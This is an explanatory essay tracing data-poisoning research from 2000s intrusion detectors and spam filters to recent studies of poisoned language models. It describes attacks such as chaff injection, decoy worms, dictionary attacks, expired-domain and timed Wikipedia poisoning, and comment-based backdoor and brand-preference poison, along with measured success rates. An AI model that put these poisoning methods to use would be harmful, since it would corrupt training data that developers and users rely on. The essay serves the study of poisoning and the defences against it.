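# What the Poisoning of 2000s Intrusion Detectors Taught the Study of Poisoned Large Models

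## Learned detectors, large models and the basic terms of poisoning

Data poisoning is an attack on a program that learns from examples. The attacker adds or alters training examples so that the trained program behaves as the attacker wants. Between about 2005 and 2012, security researchers developed much of the subject by studying programs that guard computer networks. Large language models, the systems behind chatbots, now learn from web pages, sample conversations and human ratings that strangers can contribute to, and researchers have more recently studied how poisoned data affects these models.

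The older work concerned intrusion detection systems, which watch network traffic and raise an alarm at signs of a break-in. At first, experts wrote the rules that separated normal traffic from intrusions. These rules often missed new kinds of intrusion, so researchers turned to programs that learn the difference from data (Barreno, Nelson and colleagues, 2006, *Can Machine Learning Be Secure?*). A detector can miss an intrusion (a false negative) or flag something harmless (a false positive). False positives are damaging because an operator who gets too many false alarms will switch the detector off.

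### The centroid detector

An anomaly detector learns what normal traffic looks like and raises an alarm at whatever differs from it. The centroid detector is about the simplest one possible. A program turns each piece of traffic, say one request to a web server, into a list of numbers, such as how often each character occurs in it. Each list is a point in a space with many dimensions. Training consists of averaging the n points in the training data:

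c = (x₁ + x₂ + … + xₙ) / n

The average c is the centroid, the centre of a ball with radius r. A new point x counts as normal if it lies within distance r of c; otherwise the detector raises an alarm. *Security Analysis of Online Centroid Anomaly Detection* (Kloft and Laskov, 2012) lists many security applications of this method and notes that a standard mathematical device, the kernel function, lets the boundary take much more complicated shapes than a ball.

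Normal traffic, however, varies with the time of day, and activity on a single computer depends on which applications are running. A centre computed once soon becomes outdated, so operators have to update it regularly, in the extreme case after every new point. Nobody can inspect each point by hand first, so Kloft and Laskov analyse a detector that adds a new point to its training data only if the current ball contains it. Barreno and colleagues had studied the same arrangement in 2006 and described the detector as bootstrapping itself.

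How far a new point moves the centre depends on the detector's memory. If the detector keeps every point it has ever accepted, each newcomer counts for less than the one before, and the centre grows sluggish. That makes it hard for an attacker to move, but it also stops the detector from following honest changes in the traffic. The alternative is to keep only n points and drop an old one whenever a new one arrives:

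new centre = c + (x − x_old) / n

Here a new point always has weight 1/n. In the variant that discards the centre itself, with n at 1,000, a new point on the edge of the ball moves the centre by a thousandth of the radius. The radius stays fixed. Operators usually set it by hand after looking at false alarms, and Kloft and Laskov point out that attackers could also poison a learned radius.

### The PCA detector

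Some intrusions do not show up in any single request. A denial-of-service attack floods a target with more traffic than it can handle, but each message may look ordinary. *Diagnosing Network-Wide Traffic Anomalies* (Lakhina, Crovella and Diot, 2004) presented a detector for such surges in backbone networks, the long-distance networks that join cities.

All the traffic that enters a backbone in one city and leaves it in another forms a flow, which may cross several links. Measuring every flow separately was too expensive for most operators. They already counted the bytes on each link, but a surge in one flow tends to be hard to see in the link's total because other flows share the link. Lakhina and colleagues therefore looked at all the links at once. They put a week of measurements into a table with one column per link and one row for every ten minutes, or 1,008 rows. The data came from the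 49-link European backbone of the American company Sprint and from Abilene, a 41-link network that mainly served US universities.

Principal component analysis, or PCA, finds the direction in which such data varies most, then the direction at right angles to it that holds most of the remaining variation, and so on. Although both networks had more than 40 links, three or four directions held the vast majority of the variation. The main reason is that traffic on all the links rises and falls with the same daily rhythm. Lakhina and colleagues took the first four directions as a description of normal traffic. For a new set of measurements y, the detector computes

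y = ŷ + ỹ

where ŷ is the part that the normal directions can reproduce and ỹ is the residual, the part left over. It raises an alarm when the squared length of ỹ exceeds a threshold, which the operator derives from an acceptable rate of false alarms. A busy Tuesday afternoon raises all the links in the usual proportions and leaves a small residual. A surge that lifts four links and leaves the rest alone breaks the proportions, even if none of the four looks odd by itself.

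This worked well on unpoisoned data. In one Sprint week, the detector caught all nine large surges that a separate analysis of the flows had found, with one false alarm in 999 normal intervals. On the noisier Abilene data, it caught five of six, with ten false alarms. Lakhina and colleagues also noticed that surges were harder to detect on flows whose traffic already varied a lot, because the normal directions align more closely with those flows. In *Evading Anomaly Detection through Variance Injection Attacks on PCA*, Rubinstein, Nelson and colleagues (2008) simulated an attacker who creates this variability on purpose by sending chaff, extra traffic meant only to distort what a detector learns. The chaff makes the chosen flow more variable, and PCA treats the added variation as normal, so a later flood along that flow leaves a smaller residual.

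The case for frequent retraining was weaker for this detector than for the centroid detector. Lakhina and colleagues cited earlier evidence that the normal directions stay fairly stable from week to week, and thought that recomputing them occasionally would be enough. Rubinstein and colleagues simulated an attacker who distorts the training data during one week and floods the target the next. However often the detector is retrained, its data comes from the working network, and nobody certifies it as clean. Huang, Joseph and colleagues (2011) write in *Adversarial Machine Learning* that the attack breaks the method's assumption that its training traffic contains nothing malicious.

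### Signature generators

Unlike the centroid and PCA detectors, which learn what is normal, a signature generator learns what is malicious. Signature generators usually targeted worms, programs that spread by themselves from computer to computer through software flaws. Intrusion detection systems blocked known worms with signatures, patterns of bytes that occur in a worm's traffic and hardly anywhere else. Experts wrote these by hand, typically hours or days after a worm's release, by which time it might have spread widely.

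Several research systems already generated signatures automatically, but they looked for one long string of bytes that every copy of the worm shared. A worm that scrambles its own code with each infection has no such string. Newsome, Karp and Song (2005) based *Polygraph* on the observation that even this kind of worm must keep certain fixed fragments in its message to steer the victim's software to the flawed code. They surveyed more than fifteen known flaws and found that nearly all required some fixed content. Each fragment is short and may appear in innocent traffic, but the combination is distinctive.

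Polygraph, the system they built on this idea, relies on a separate program to sort traffic into a suspicious pool and an innocuous pool. That program might treat traffic as suspicious if it comes from a machine that is scanning the network for openings, or if it arrives at a honeypot, a decoy computer that no honest user has reason to contact. Polygraph then extracts every byte string that occurs in enough of the suspicious samples. In the experiments, a string had to be at least two bytes long and occur in at least three samples. From these strings, Polygraph builds one of three types of signature. A conjunction signature matches traffic that contains all the strings, in any order, while a subsequence signature also requires the right order. A Bayes signature scores each string by how much more common it is in the suspicious pool than in innocuous traffic, and matches when the scores of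 the strings present add up to more than a threshold.

Newsome and colleagues tried this on a worm aimed at web servers and counted false positives among 125,301 web requests. The best single string wrongly matched about ten of them, the conjunction three and the ordered subsequence one. None of these signatures missed a copy of the worm. Three samples were enough to learn from. Signatures learned from only two included strings that the samples shared by coincidence, so they failed to match any further copies.

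A signature generator has to keep learning because worms keep changing. A new worm needs a new signature, and if an old worm drops a string it never needed, the conjunction and subsequence signatures stop matching and Polygraph has to generate them again. The comparison data ages too, and Newsome and colleagues suggested drawing the innocuous pool from a moving window of local traffic. They expected accidental sorting errors, so they had Polygraph group similar samples to keep stray innocent traffic from spoiling the signatures. But the useful samples in the suspicious pool come from attackers by design, so the defender cannot simply refuse to learn from hostile data.

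### How developers train a language model

A language model is a program that predicts text one token at a time. Tokens here are words or pieces of words, not the byte strings that Newsome and colleagues called tokens. Developers train a model in stages, each starting from the result of the previous one.

Pretraining comes first and uses by far the most data, most of it from the web. The training program adjusts the model so as to raise the sum

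log P(x₁) + log P(x₂ | x₁) + log P(x₃ | x₁, x₂) + …

over all the text in the collection, where each term is the logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the token that actually came next. *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (2026) sets out this objective and the stages that follow it. The procedure involves no separate labels. The person who writes a web page supplies both the question (the text so far) and the correct answer (the next word). In spam filtering, by contrast, a defender who labels messages carefully by hand can at least stop the attacker from choosing the label, as Barreno, Nelson and colleagues (2010) remark in *The security of machine learning*.

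Pretraining produces a base model, which writes fluently but tends to continue the text of an instruction instead of following it. Developers correct this with instruction tuning, also called supervised fine-tuning. They collect example requests with good answers and train the model to predict the answers.

Preference training then teaches the model which answers people prefer. In the best-known version, reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare answers that a model has produced, and developers train a second network, the reward model, to predict those judgements. The language model then writes new answers, the reward model scores them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. *From Tokens To Agents* (2026) explains that a newer method, direct preference optimization, skips the reward model and adjusts the language model directly from the comparisons. An attacker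 who can submit false judgements therefore influences the language model through the reward model in the older method and directly in the newer one.

Many developers now add a stage called midtraining between pretraining and instruction tuning. *Midtraining Bridges Pretraining and Posttraining Distributions* (2025) describes it as using more specialised data, such as code and mathematics, in an amount between that of the pretraining collection and the much smaller sets that come after. *K2-Horizon* (2026), which covers a family of open models, reports that some were pretrained on about 22 trillion tokens and midtrained on about 1.9 trillion.

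The poison rate is the share of the training data that the attacker supplied, and the poison count is the number of poisoned items. The same count gives a much lower rate in a larger training set. One hundred poisoned messages among 10,000 give a rate of 1 per cent, but 100 poisoned web pages of 1,000 tokens each, in a collection of 22 trillion tokens, give a rate of about one in 220 million.

A centroid detector repeats the same kind of training on fresh traffic for as long as it runs, while a language model goes through several kinds of training in turn. Poison from pretraining therefore affects the finished model only if it survives instruction tuning and preference training. *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (2026) tests whether it does in models that carry out actions on a computer.

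### The taxonomy of 2006

In *Can Machine Learning Be Secure?*, Barreno and colleagues gave the field its first common vocabulary. They reserved "attack" for attempts on the learning system and used "intrusion" for attempts on the computers it protects. In the PCA example, sending chaff is the attack, and the flood that follows is the intrusion. They also classified attacks along three axes.

The first axis is influence. A causative attack uses the training data to change what the system learns. An exploratory attack leaves the training alone and looks for weaknesses in the finished system, for instance by sending probes and watching the response. *Poisoning Attacks against Support Vector Machines* (2012) defines poisoning as a causative attack in which the attacker injects specially made points into the training data. The term now also covers changes to existing training data.

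Specificity is the second axis. A targeted attack concerns one input or a small set of inputs, whereas an indiscriminate attack concerns a very broad class, such as any intrusion that the detector might miss. Barreno and colleagues describe specificity as a continuous spectrum between the two.

The remaining axis is the kind of security violation. An integrity attack produces false negatives, so that intrusions pass as normal. An availability attack produces so many errors, false negatives and false positives alike, that the system becomes effectively unusable. Since the axes are independent, they yield eight classes of attack. Four of these are causative:

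| Causative attacks | Integrity | Availability |
|---|---|---|
| **Targeted** | Let one particular intrusion through. Example: a detector learns to accept the one exploit that the attacker plans to use. | Make the system unusable for one person or service. Example: a spam filter learns to block a competitor's messages. |
| **Indiscriminate** | Let at least one intrusion through, no matter which. Example: a spammer with many versions of a message needs the filter to miss any one of them. | Make the whole system unusable. Example: a spam filter blocks so much ordinary mail that its owner turns it off. |

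The 2006 paper analyses one attack in detail, a targeted integrity attack that moves the ball of a centroid detector until it covers a chosen point, and derives a lower bound on the attacker's effort. It also warns that gradual attacks on a continuously retrained system may be hard to notice, and suggests some defences that it calls speculative. Huang and colleagues later classified the chaff attack on the PCA detector as a targeted integrity attack too. They classified two attacks on signature generators as availability attacks, because both make the poisoned generator block legitimate traffic.

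The meaning of "availability" has shifted a little. The 2006 definition identifies an availability attack by the large number of errors it causes, whether false positives or false negatives. In the 2010 version, such attacks work "usually via false positives", so the type of error becomes the distinguishing feature. In 2011, Huang and colleagues returned to the 2006 wording and added a third violation, privacy, for attacks that extract confidential information from the learner.

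The word "targeted" causes more confusion. In the 2006 scheme its opposite is "indiscriminate", and an availability attack can be either. Much of the later writing treats "targeted" and "availability" as alternatives. The 2023 edition of a guide by NIST, the US standards institute, has parallel headings for availability poisoning, targeted poisoning and backdoor poisoning. *Evolving Safety Landscape of Multi-modal Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, similarly contrasts attacks that degrade overall performance with backdoor attacks that cause targeted misbehaviour. This is understandable, since these pairs compare indiscriminate availability attacks with something close to targeted integrity attacks, but it leaves out targeted availability attacks. Suppose that a poisoned model answers every question normally except those about one company, to which it replies with gibberish. This is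 an availability attack because it makes the model useless for that subject, and it is targeted because it affects no other.

Backdoors fit the old scheme less neatly. A backdoor is a planted behaviour that stays hidden until a certain input, the trigger, appears. The trigger may be a single rare phrase, which makes the attack seem targeted, but the attacker can attach that phrase to any request. Language models also do not sort traffic into intrusions and normal events, so an integrity attack in the 2006 sense has no exact counterpart in them. Researchers instead report the attack success rate, the share of test inputs on which the attacker's chosen behaviour appears. The corresponding figure for the poisoned PCA detector was the false negative rate, the share of floods that it missed.

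## How outsiders get data into a training set

A causative attack requires a way to reach the training data. In the detector research, the attacker was usually an outsider who could not open the defender's files but could send traffic to the network. Kloft and Laskov describe this in terms of file permissions. The attacker has no "write" permission, so cannot change the stored data, but has "append" permission because the detector learns from new traffic that nobody has verified. In their example, the operator of a web application can secure the data on the server but cannot easily keep hostile requests out of the incoming traffic.

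A centroid detector learns only from points within a certain distance of its centre, so an attacker has to send points that already look normal. Traffic from honest users also pulls the centre back. Kloft and Laskov first analyse an attacker who supplies all the traffic, then one who supplies at most a fixed fraction of it. In both cases they assume the detector started from clean data.

Kloft and Laskov were more generous about what the attacker knows. They assumed the attacker knows the algorithm, following Kerckhoffs's principle, a rule from cryptography that a system's security must not depend on keeping its workings secret. They also assumed the attacker knows the exact state of the trained model throughout the attack, reasoning that anyone who listens in on the protected application can collect nearly the same data as the detector. That is plausible, although listening in requires a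 better position on the network than sending requests does.

### Decoys for a signature generator

A signature generator learns from suspicious traffic, so here the attacker wants the traffic to be flagged. *Misleading Worm Signature Generators Using Deliberate Noise Injection* (Perdisci, Dagon and colleagues, 2006) describes a worm that sends a decoy message with every copy of itself. The decoy does not have to break into anything, so the attacker can choose its contents freely. It resembles the accompanying copy of the worm but lacks the fixed fragments the worm needs to work. If both messages enter the suspicious pool, the generator may build its signature from the meaningless bytes they share.

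Whether the decoy gets into the pool depends on how the defender fills it. A simple honeypot collects both the decoy and the worm. So does a scan detector, which collects everything a machine sends once that machine has contacted more than a set number of unused addresses. Other programs flag messages with unusual byte frequencies. The attacker gives the decoy the same frequencies as the worm, so a program that flags one will very likely flag the other.

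A worm that sends out decoys can also fool a double honeypot, which has an outer layer of real machines and collects only what they send out after a worm infects them. The outer layer ignores the first decoy because it infects nothing. But once the worm infects a machine there, it sends out a new copy of itself with a new decoy, and the inner layer collects both. Sending a decoy with each copy therefore works against all four methods, and the attacker does not need to know which one the defender uses.

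Newsome, Karp and Song, in *Paragraph* (2006), called this attack "suspicious pool poisoning" and suggested that a defender could monitor the program under attack and admit to the pool only messages that take control of it. Such monitoring slows a server considerably, but the defender needs it only for collecting training samples. They then showed that this defense is not enough. Their "delusive" adversary needs no control over the labels. It sends only genuine worm samples, which the defender labels correctly, but adds misleading features to them. This still prevented Polygraph from learning an accurate signature, or severely delayed it.

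### Chaff from one network site

Rubinstein and colleagues gave their attacker control of one of the 12 points of presence on the Abilene backbone network, the sites where traffic enters and leaves the network. All the chaff came from that one site.

The chaff raises some of the numbers in the PCA detector's training table but adds no items, because the table already has a row for every time interval. Huang and colleagues therefore distinguish two models of corruption. In the insertion model, the attacker can add a few items with any content, as a spammer does with messages. In the alteration model, the attacker can change any or all of the items, but only to a limited degree. The chaff attack fits the alteration model because an attacker who can add traffic to the network can make limited changes to the table's existing rows.

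Huang and colleagues also assume that this attacker cannot exceed the links' maximum capacity, and cannot delay or discard other people's traffic. They rule out falsifying the measurement reports because the attacker wants to stay unnoticed until the flood. They compare an attacker who adds chaff at random with one who sees the current traffic at the compromised site and one who knows the traffic on every link, including future traffic. They say this last attacker's knowledge is impossible to achieve, and that they studied it to understand the limits of the attack.

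In the same paper, Huang and colleagues chose which attacks on a spam filter to study based on the attacker's access. The attacker writes the messages, but the user labels them. It is hard to trick a user into marking spam as legitimate, and easier to send something odd that the user will mark as spam. Huang and colleagues therefore dismissed as unrealistic any integrity attack that needs spam labelled as legitimate, and developed an availability attack instead.

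### Expired domains and timed edits

A model trained on a large web dataset does not learn from a live stream of data, so an outsider has to get poisoned data into the dataset another way. In *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical*, Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues (2023) found two ways to do this without breaking into any system.

One method exploits the way researchers share image collections. LAION-400M, for example, contains about 400 million captioned images, but its maintainers publish only the captions and the images' web addresses because of storage costs, privacy and copyright. Anyone who wants to train on the collection has to download the images from those addresses. Some website owners let their domain names expire, and anyone can then buy the name and serve a different image from the old address. Carlini and colleagues call this split-view poisoning, because the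 maintainer and the later user see different content.

"Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets Is Practical" measured how much of several image collections an attacker could control by buying expired domains. In 2023, $60 would have been enough to control 0.01 per cent of LAION-400M, or some 40,000 images. For $1,000, an attacker could have controlled at least 0.05 per cent of LAION-400M, or at least 0.61 per cent of FaceScrub, a much smaller set of face photographs from 2014. Older collections contained more expired domains, but new ones were also vulnerable. When COYO-700M appeared in August 2022, $1,000 was already enough to control 0.1 per cent of its images, because some domains had expired during the nearly year-long process of gathering them.

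An attacker who buys an expired domain can only poison copies of a collection downloaded after the purchase. To count these downloads, Carlini and colleagues bought six expired domains for each of ten collections and logged the requests, answering each with an error message. In six months, they could have poisoned more than 800 downloads. They also searched two collections for signs that someone had already carried out this attack and found none.

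Someone who buys a domain can replace items already in the collection but cannot add new ones, the reverse of the access that Kloft and Laskov described. The buyer also has no control over the captions, but this turned out to matter little because the buyer can choose domains whose images already have useful captions. Carlini and colleagues tested this on their own copy of LAION-400M by replacing 1,000 images, a poison rate of 0.00025 per cent. Attempts to make the trained model assign one particular picture to a wrong category succeeded in 60 per cent of cases. In a second test, an image filter wrongly classified a chosen picture as unsafe more than 90 per cent of the time.

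The other route goes through Wikipedia, which language-model developers use heavily. Anyone can edit an article, but volunteers often undo vandalism within minutes. Developers, however, train on snapshots that Wikipedia publishes twice a month, not on the live site. A snapshot keeps whatever an article contained when it was copied, even if a volunteer corrects the article soon afterwards. Articles are copied in a predictable order, so an attacker can estimate when a given article will be copied, usually to within about half an hour.

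Carlini and colleagues estimated how many malicious edits would enter a Wikipedia snapshot without making any themselves. They combined the errors in their predictions of when articles would be copied with 18 months of records on how quickly volunteers undo edits. A malicious edit enters the snapshot if it is made before the article is copied and survives until then, so an attacker has to edit early enough to be copied but late enough to avoid a correction. They estimated that, with the best timing, 6.5 per cent of malicious edits to English articles would get in. Many smaller editions were easier to poison, and the median across the other languages they examined was 8.2 per cent. They do not expect anyone to reach such shares in practice, because Wikipedia limits how fast people can edit and blocks abusive addresses, but an attacker interested in a few articles would not need to.

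Maintainers responded to the first attack with cryptographic hashes. A hash is a short code computed from a file, and any change to the file produces a different code. Six collections now publish the hashes of their original images, and Carlini and colleagues added an option to check them to the most popular download tool. The check stops the attack, but it also discards every image that a website has merely resized or recompressed. One collection from 2018 had 3.3 million images, of which 2.9 million were still online in 2023 but only 1.1 million still matched their hashes. Three large collections that appeared after the first version of the paper had no hashes.

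Two defences have been proposed for Wikipedia: copying articles in random order, or holding each snapshot back for a while and applying the corrections that trusted editors make in the meantime. Researchers at Wikimedia, the organisation behind Wikipedia, acknowledged the weakness these defences address. Neither would work well for Common Crawl, the huge public archive of web pages from which developers take much of their pretraining text, because it has no editors and no trusted original to compare a page with.

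### Comments on other people's pages

*Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues, 2026) studies an attacker who posts comments under articles and blog entries. This access is close to that in the detector research, where attackers could append to the training data. The attacker uses the web like any other visitor, does not know which pages a developer will collect, and cannot see or alter the training process. The attacker's only other help is the filtering tools that some developers publish.

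A comment has to pass several stages before a model learns from it, and Graf and colleagues multiply the probabilities:

P(included) = P(page accepts comments) × P(comment captured) × P(page not filtered out)

The second and third factors each apply only to pages that passed the previous stage. To estimate the first, Graf and colleagues scanned 181,857 pages from a recent part of Common Crawl and found comments on 3.4 per cent. They replaced the comments in the stored copies of these pages with their own short questions and answers, 37.5 words long on average, without posting anything on real websites. Then they ran the pages through the tools used for Dolma 3, an open pretraining collection. The program that separates a page's text from its menus and layout kept 71.9 per cent of the comments.

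Filtering removed far more. Simple rules about length, repetition and symbols kept 28.8 per cent of the pages. An English-language filter kept 40.4 per cent of those, and a quality filter kept 47.1 per cent of what remained, so 5.5 per cent survived all three. Multiplying 3.4, 71.9 and 5.5 per cent gives a probability of inclusion of about 0.13 per cent.

Most of these losses had little to do with the poison. Pages with their original comments survived filtering 7.2 per cent of the time, not much more often than the poisoned pages. The filters assess whole pages, and one short comment seems to affect the result very little. For the same reason, the attacker gains little by polishing the comment. Graf and colleagues had a language model rewrite comments over several rounds, with feedback on which earlier versions had survived, and survival rates did not significantly improve.

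Graf and colleagues point out that 0.13 per cent of Common Crawl is more than Wikipedia's share of Dolma 3, which is 0.067 per cent of documents. That comparison assumes that an attacker comments on every page with a comment section, including pages that require an account. In a separate count of comment systems, only 23 per cent of pages with comments had a form that people could use without an account. If an attacker could use only those forms and the other factors stayed the same, the probability would fall from 0.13 to about 0.03 per cent. Defences against automated posting, which do not show up in a stored page, would lower it further.

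The number of attempts matters more to an attacker than the share of the web they poison. The number of attempts needed is roughly the number of poisoned pages the attacker wants in the collection divided by the chance that each is included. Other researchers had planted backdoors with 250 documents. If each page has a 0.13 per cent chance of inclusion, getting 250 into the collection would take about 190,000 attempts, which Graf and colleagues consider feasible with automated posting.

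Some developers now have a language model rewrite web pages in cleaner prose before training, which removes some kinds of poison far more often than others. Claims that one brand is better than another survived rewriting in 65.3 per cent of documents, a trigger string attached to harmful answers in 6.7 per cent, and gibberish in 1.2 per cent. Advertisements, another way to place text on other people's pages, failed before the rewriting stage. More than a million advertising slots in Common Crawl contained no text advertisements, because the advertisements load only when a browser runs the page's scripts. Even when Graf and colleagues ran the scripts on 10,000 pages, they found no advertiser's words in the page text.

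To test how poison in the training set affects a model, the researchers trained models from scratch with 65 million to 1.3 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a model. They mixed the poison directly into the training text, at 0.001, 0.01 or 0.1 per cent of all tokens. The poison favoured one of two rivals: Citroën over Renault, Boeing over Airbus, or Pfizer over Moderna. For each pair they wrote 60 questions with answers, used 40 as poison and kept 20 for testing. The test compared two versions of an answer that differed only in which rival they praised, and recorded how often the model gave the attacker's version a higher probability. Clean models did so 51 to 57 per cent of the time. The table shows the increase over a clean model of the same size, in percentage points, before and after instruction tuning on clean data.

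| Parameters | Before, 0.001% | Before, 0.01% | Before, 0.1% | After, 0.001% | After, 0.01% | After, 0.1% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 65 million | +3.0 | +9.5 | +18.6 | +1.8 | +5.5 | +7.4 |
| 150 million | +4.7 | +16.0 | +20.1 | +3.1 | +5.3 | +5.6 |
| 260 million | +6.5 | +15.1 | +19.6 | +4.2 | +2.9 | +4.9 |
| 709 million | +11.1 | +17.6 | +20.7 | +1.5 | +2.7 | +0.9 |
| 1.3 billion | +11.2 | +18.7 | +19.0 | +2.3 | +3.3 | +2.6 |

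The effect is clear before instruction tuning, and at the lowest poisoning rate it grows with model size. But the larger models also received more poisoned text, because Graf and colleagues trained each model on about 40 tokens per parameter. At a fixed rate, the largest model therefore received 20 times as many poisoned tokens as the smallest.

Instruction tuning removed most of the effect, especially in the larger models. At the highest poisoning rate, the smallest model kept about 40 per cent of its shift, while the two largest kept less than 15 per cent, or one to three points on a test with 20 questions for each pair of rivals. The poison in these tests was formatted as a conversation between a user and an assistant, which a filter could easily spot. When Graf and colleagues removed all the speaker labels, so that the poison read like ordinary prose, the largest model's shift after tuning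 was −0.3 points.

The two halves of the study also concern different amounts of poison. For the largest model, even the lowest poisoning rate means about 520,000 poisoned tokens, or roughly 10,000 comments of 50 tokens each in the finished training set. At the estimated probability, getting that many in would take about 8 million attempts. The study gives good evidence that strangers' comments reach pretraining data. Its evidence that such comments would sway a finished chatbot is much weaker, and the trend with model size points against this, although the largest model, at 1.3 billion parameters, is small by current standards.

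### Label control and full knowledge

In the years between the detector papers and these web studies, many researchers assumed that the attacker could do more than add data. *Poisoning Attacks against Support Vector Machines* is an early example. Its attack improves a poisoned point step by step, retraining the model after each step to measure the damage. The attacker therefore needs a copy of the training set, and also chooses the point's label.

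"Poisoning Attacks against Support Vector Machines" notes that an attacker usually cannot reach an existing training database but may be able to supply new data, for instance to websites and honeypots that collect malicious software. The paper still assumes that the attacker knows the training set. It calls this "generally, an unrealistic assumption" but defends it on two grounds. A real attacker could use similar data instead, and the result shows the worst that an attacker could do. Early detector research had also assumed worst-case knowledge. Kloft and Laskov let their attacker see the trained model, and Huang and colleagues let theirs know all future traffic.

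Perdisci and Rubinstein treated the way poisoned data enters the training set as part of the attack, but some later papers dropped the question. *Towards Poisoning of Deep Learning Algorithms with Back-gradient Optimization* (2017) mentions data collected "in the wild" and cites the work on the PCA detector, but assumes that the attacker controls a fraction of the training data. Carlini and colleagues argue that this kind of assumption became the norm, and that a vast literature "first presumes" that an adversary can modify the dataset, then studies the damage, how to hide the poisoning, and how to defend against it. An earlier attack on image models by Carlini and Terzis had also assumed full control over the captions. In the talk *Poisoning web-scale training datasets is practical*, Carlini (2023) made a similar criticism of research on attacks against machine learning in general, saying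 that it often asks about an attack's potential impact and not about whether the attack is possible.

Researchers set aside the append-only limit largely by choice. This is reasonable when testing a defence, because a defence that withstands an all-knowing attacker will also withstand a weaker one. But an all-knowing attacker's success does not show that a stranger with a web browser could do the same. For large datasets, that possibility remained largely unexamined until people checked the price of the domain names that supplied the data.

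Language models have made some of the generous assumptions about attackers more realistic. It was implausible that an attacker could control a spam filter's training labels, but anyone whose text enters pretraining controls the labels for that text automatically. It has also become easier to find out what is in the training data. The developers of Dolma 3 and similar open collections publish their sources and filtering tools, and Graf and colleagues warn that attackers could use these to choose which pages to target.

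## Poison that makes the whole model worse

The bluntest way to poison a system's training data is an availability attack, which makes the system unusable. Attackers usually do this to a detector or filter by making it block harmless inputs.

### Allergy attacks

Perdisci and colleagues described decoy messages that led a signature generator to produce useless signatures, so the worm got through. *Allergy Attack Against Automatic Signature Generation* (Chung and Mok, 2006) described how to make a generator produce signatures that match legitimate traffic, so that the defence blocks the service it was supposed to protect.

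Autograph was open to this attack. It looks for machines that behave suspiciously and derives blocking rules from patterns in their traffic. *Exploiting Machine Learning to Subvert Your Spam Filter* (Nelson, Barreno and colleagues, 2008) summarises the attack. The attacker's machine first does something that makes Autograph mark it as suspicious, such as scanning the network. It then sends traffic that resembles ordinary requests. Autograph learns a pattern from those requests and blocks everyone else who sends similar ones. An attacker who imitates requests for a shop's payment page can therefore stop customers from paying without flooding the server.

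*Paper 4* (2007), a blog summary of the attack, traces the weakness to a mismatch between how such systems detect an attack and how they write its signature. Autograph flags senders by their behaviour but writes the signature from the content of their messages, and nothing ensures that this content is related to the behaviour that was flagged.

In 2007, Chung and Mok presented two advanced versions of the attack that succeed even if the defender checks new signatures against stored normal traffic. They also proposed measuring the damage with a metric based on PageRank, Google's method of ranking web pages by the links between them. This suits a website because losing the front page is much worse than losing an obscure one.

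### The dictionary attack

Spammers had long padded their messages with ordinary words to get them past filters. Graham-Cumming (2006), in *Does Bayesian poisoning exist?*, discusses a claim by the email security company Postini that this padding could also make filters block legitimate mail. When users corrected a filter by marking padded messages as spam, the filter would start to associate ordinary words with spam.

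Nelson and colleagues turned this side effect into a deliberate attack on SpamBayes, an open-source filter with more than 700,000 downloads. SpamBayes gives each word w a score, which apart from a small correction for rare words is

score(w) = s / (s + h)

where s is the share of spam training messages that contain the word and h is the share of legitimate ones that do. A score near 1 points to spam. To classify a new message, the filter combines the scores of up to 150 of its most telling words, then labels the message legitimate, spam or unsure.

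In the dictionary attack, the attacker sends messages that each contain an entire dictionary. The victim correctly marks them as spam, and the filter learns from them. Suppose the training set has 5,000 legitimate messages and 5,000 spam messages, and the word "quarterly" occurs in 50 of the legitimate ones and 5 of the spam. Its spam score is 0.09. After 100 dictionary messages arrive, it occurs in 105 of 5,100 spam messages and its score is 0.67. The scores of very common words hardly change, because those words already occur in thousands of messages, but the less common words that used to identify a message as legitimate now make it look like spam.

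Nelson and colleagues tested this on real mail, much of it from the energy company Enron. They trained the filter on 10,000 messages, half of them spam, and tried two word lists. One was a spelling dictionary with 98,568 words. The other contained the 90,000 most frequent words from Usenet, an old network of discussion groups, and it did more damage because it included slang and common misspellings. With 101 attack messages, or 1 per cent of the training mail, the Usenet version caused the filter to misclassify 36 per cent of legitimate messages. Nelson and colleagues judged that most users would by then gain nothing from the filter. When a simulated attacker could include every possible word, the filter soon classified all legitimate mail as spam.

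The attack was larger than the figure of 1 per cent suggests, because each message was enormous. Nelson and colleagues acknowledge that at 2 per cent of the messages, the Usenet attack contained about 6.4 times as many tokens as all the original mail, which is a poison rate of about 86 per cent by tokens. SpamBayes was vulnerable because it counts how many messages contain a word, regardless of their length, so a single message could count fully towards the scores of 90,000 words.

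### The focused attack

An attacker who knows something about a particular future message can use much shorter emails. In an example from Nelson and colleagues, a contractor wants to stop a customer from seeing competing bids. The contractor sends the customer spam that mentions the competitors' names, products and employees, and the filter learns to treat those words as signs of spam. This is a targeted availability attack, since the filter still works for other mail.

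Nelson and colleagues simulated the focused attack, which tries to make a spam filter block a particular legitimate message, on inboxes of 5,000 messages with 20 targets. When the attacker sent 300 emails and guessed 30 per cent of the target's words, the filter's classification changed for 60 per cent of the targets. A well-informed attacker could keep the target out of the inbox 90 per cent of the time. With 100 emails and half the words guessed, the attack succeeded 32 per cent of the time. A defence that measured how much each training message harmed the filter caught every dictionary-attack message. It could not detect the focused-attack messages because they affect only how the filter classifies a message that has not yet arrived.

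### Why false alarms paid

The contractor profits directly when a bid disappears, whereas a spammer benefits only from how the victim reacts to losing real mail. Someone who keeps finding real mail in the spam folder will either turn off the filter or start reading through the folder, and will see more spam either way. Similarly, an operator who switches off an intrusion detector because of false alarms leaves the network unguarded. Attackers could therefore use false positives to cause the false negatives they wanted, without disguising any particular message or intrusion.

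An attack could also succeed by making the filter label too much mail "unsure". Nelson and colleagues considered this almost as bad as blocking legitimate mail, because a filter that labels everything "unsure" saves its user no time.

### What "unusable" means for a language model

It is less clear what an attacker would gain by ruining a language model than by ruining a spam filter. A spam filter blocks the attacker's messages, so the attacker benefits when it is gone. A chatbot usually isn't protecting anyone from the attacker, so if people abandon it, the likely beneficiaries are its competitors and opponents of the technology.

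It is also harder to say when a language model has become unusable. SpamBayes only sorts mail, so its owner can judge it by how much it sorts correctly. People use the same language model to translate, write programs and answer questions, and it could get much worse at one of these tasks without getting worse at the others.

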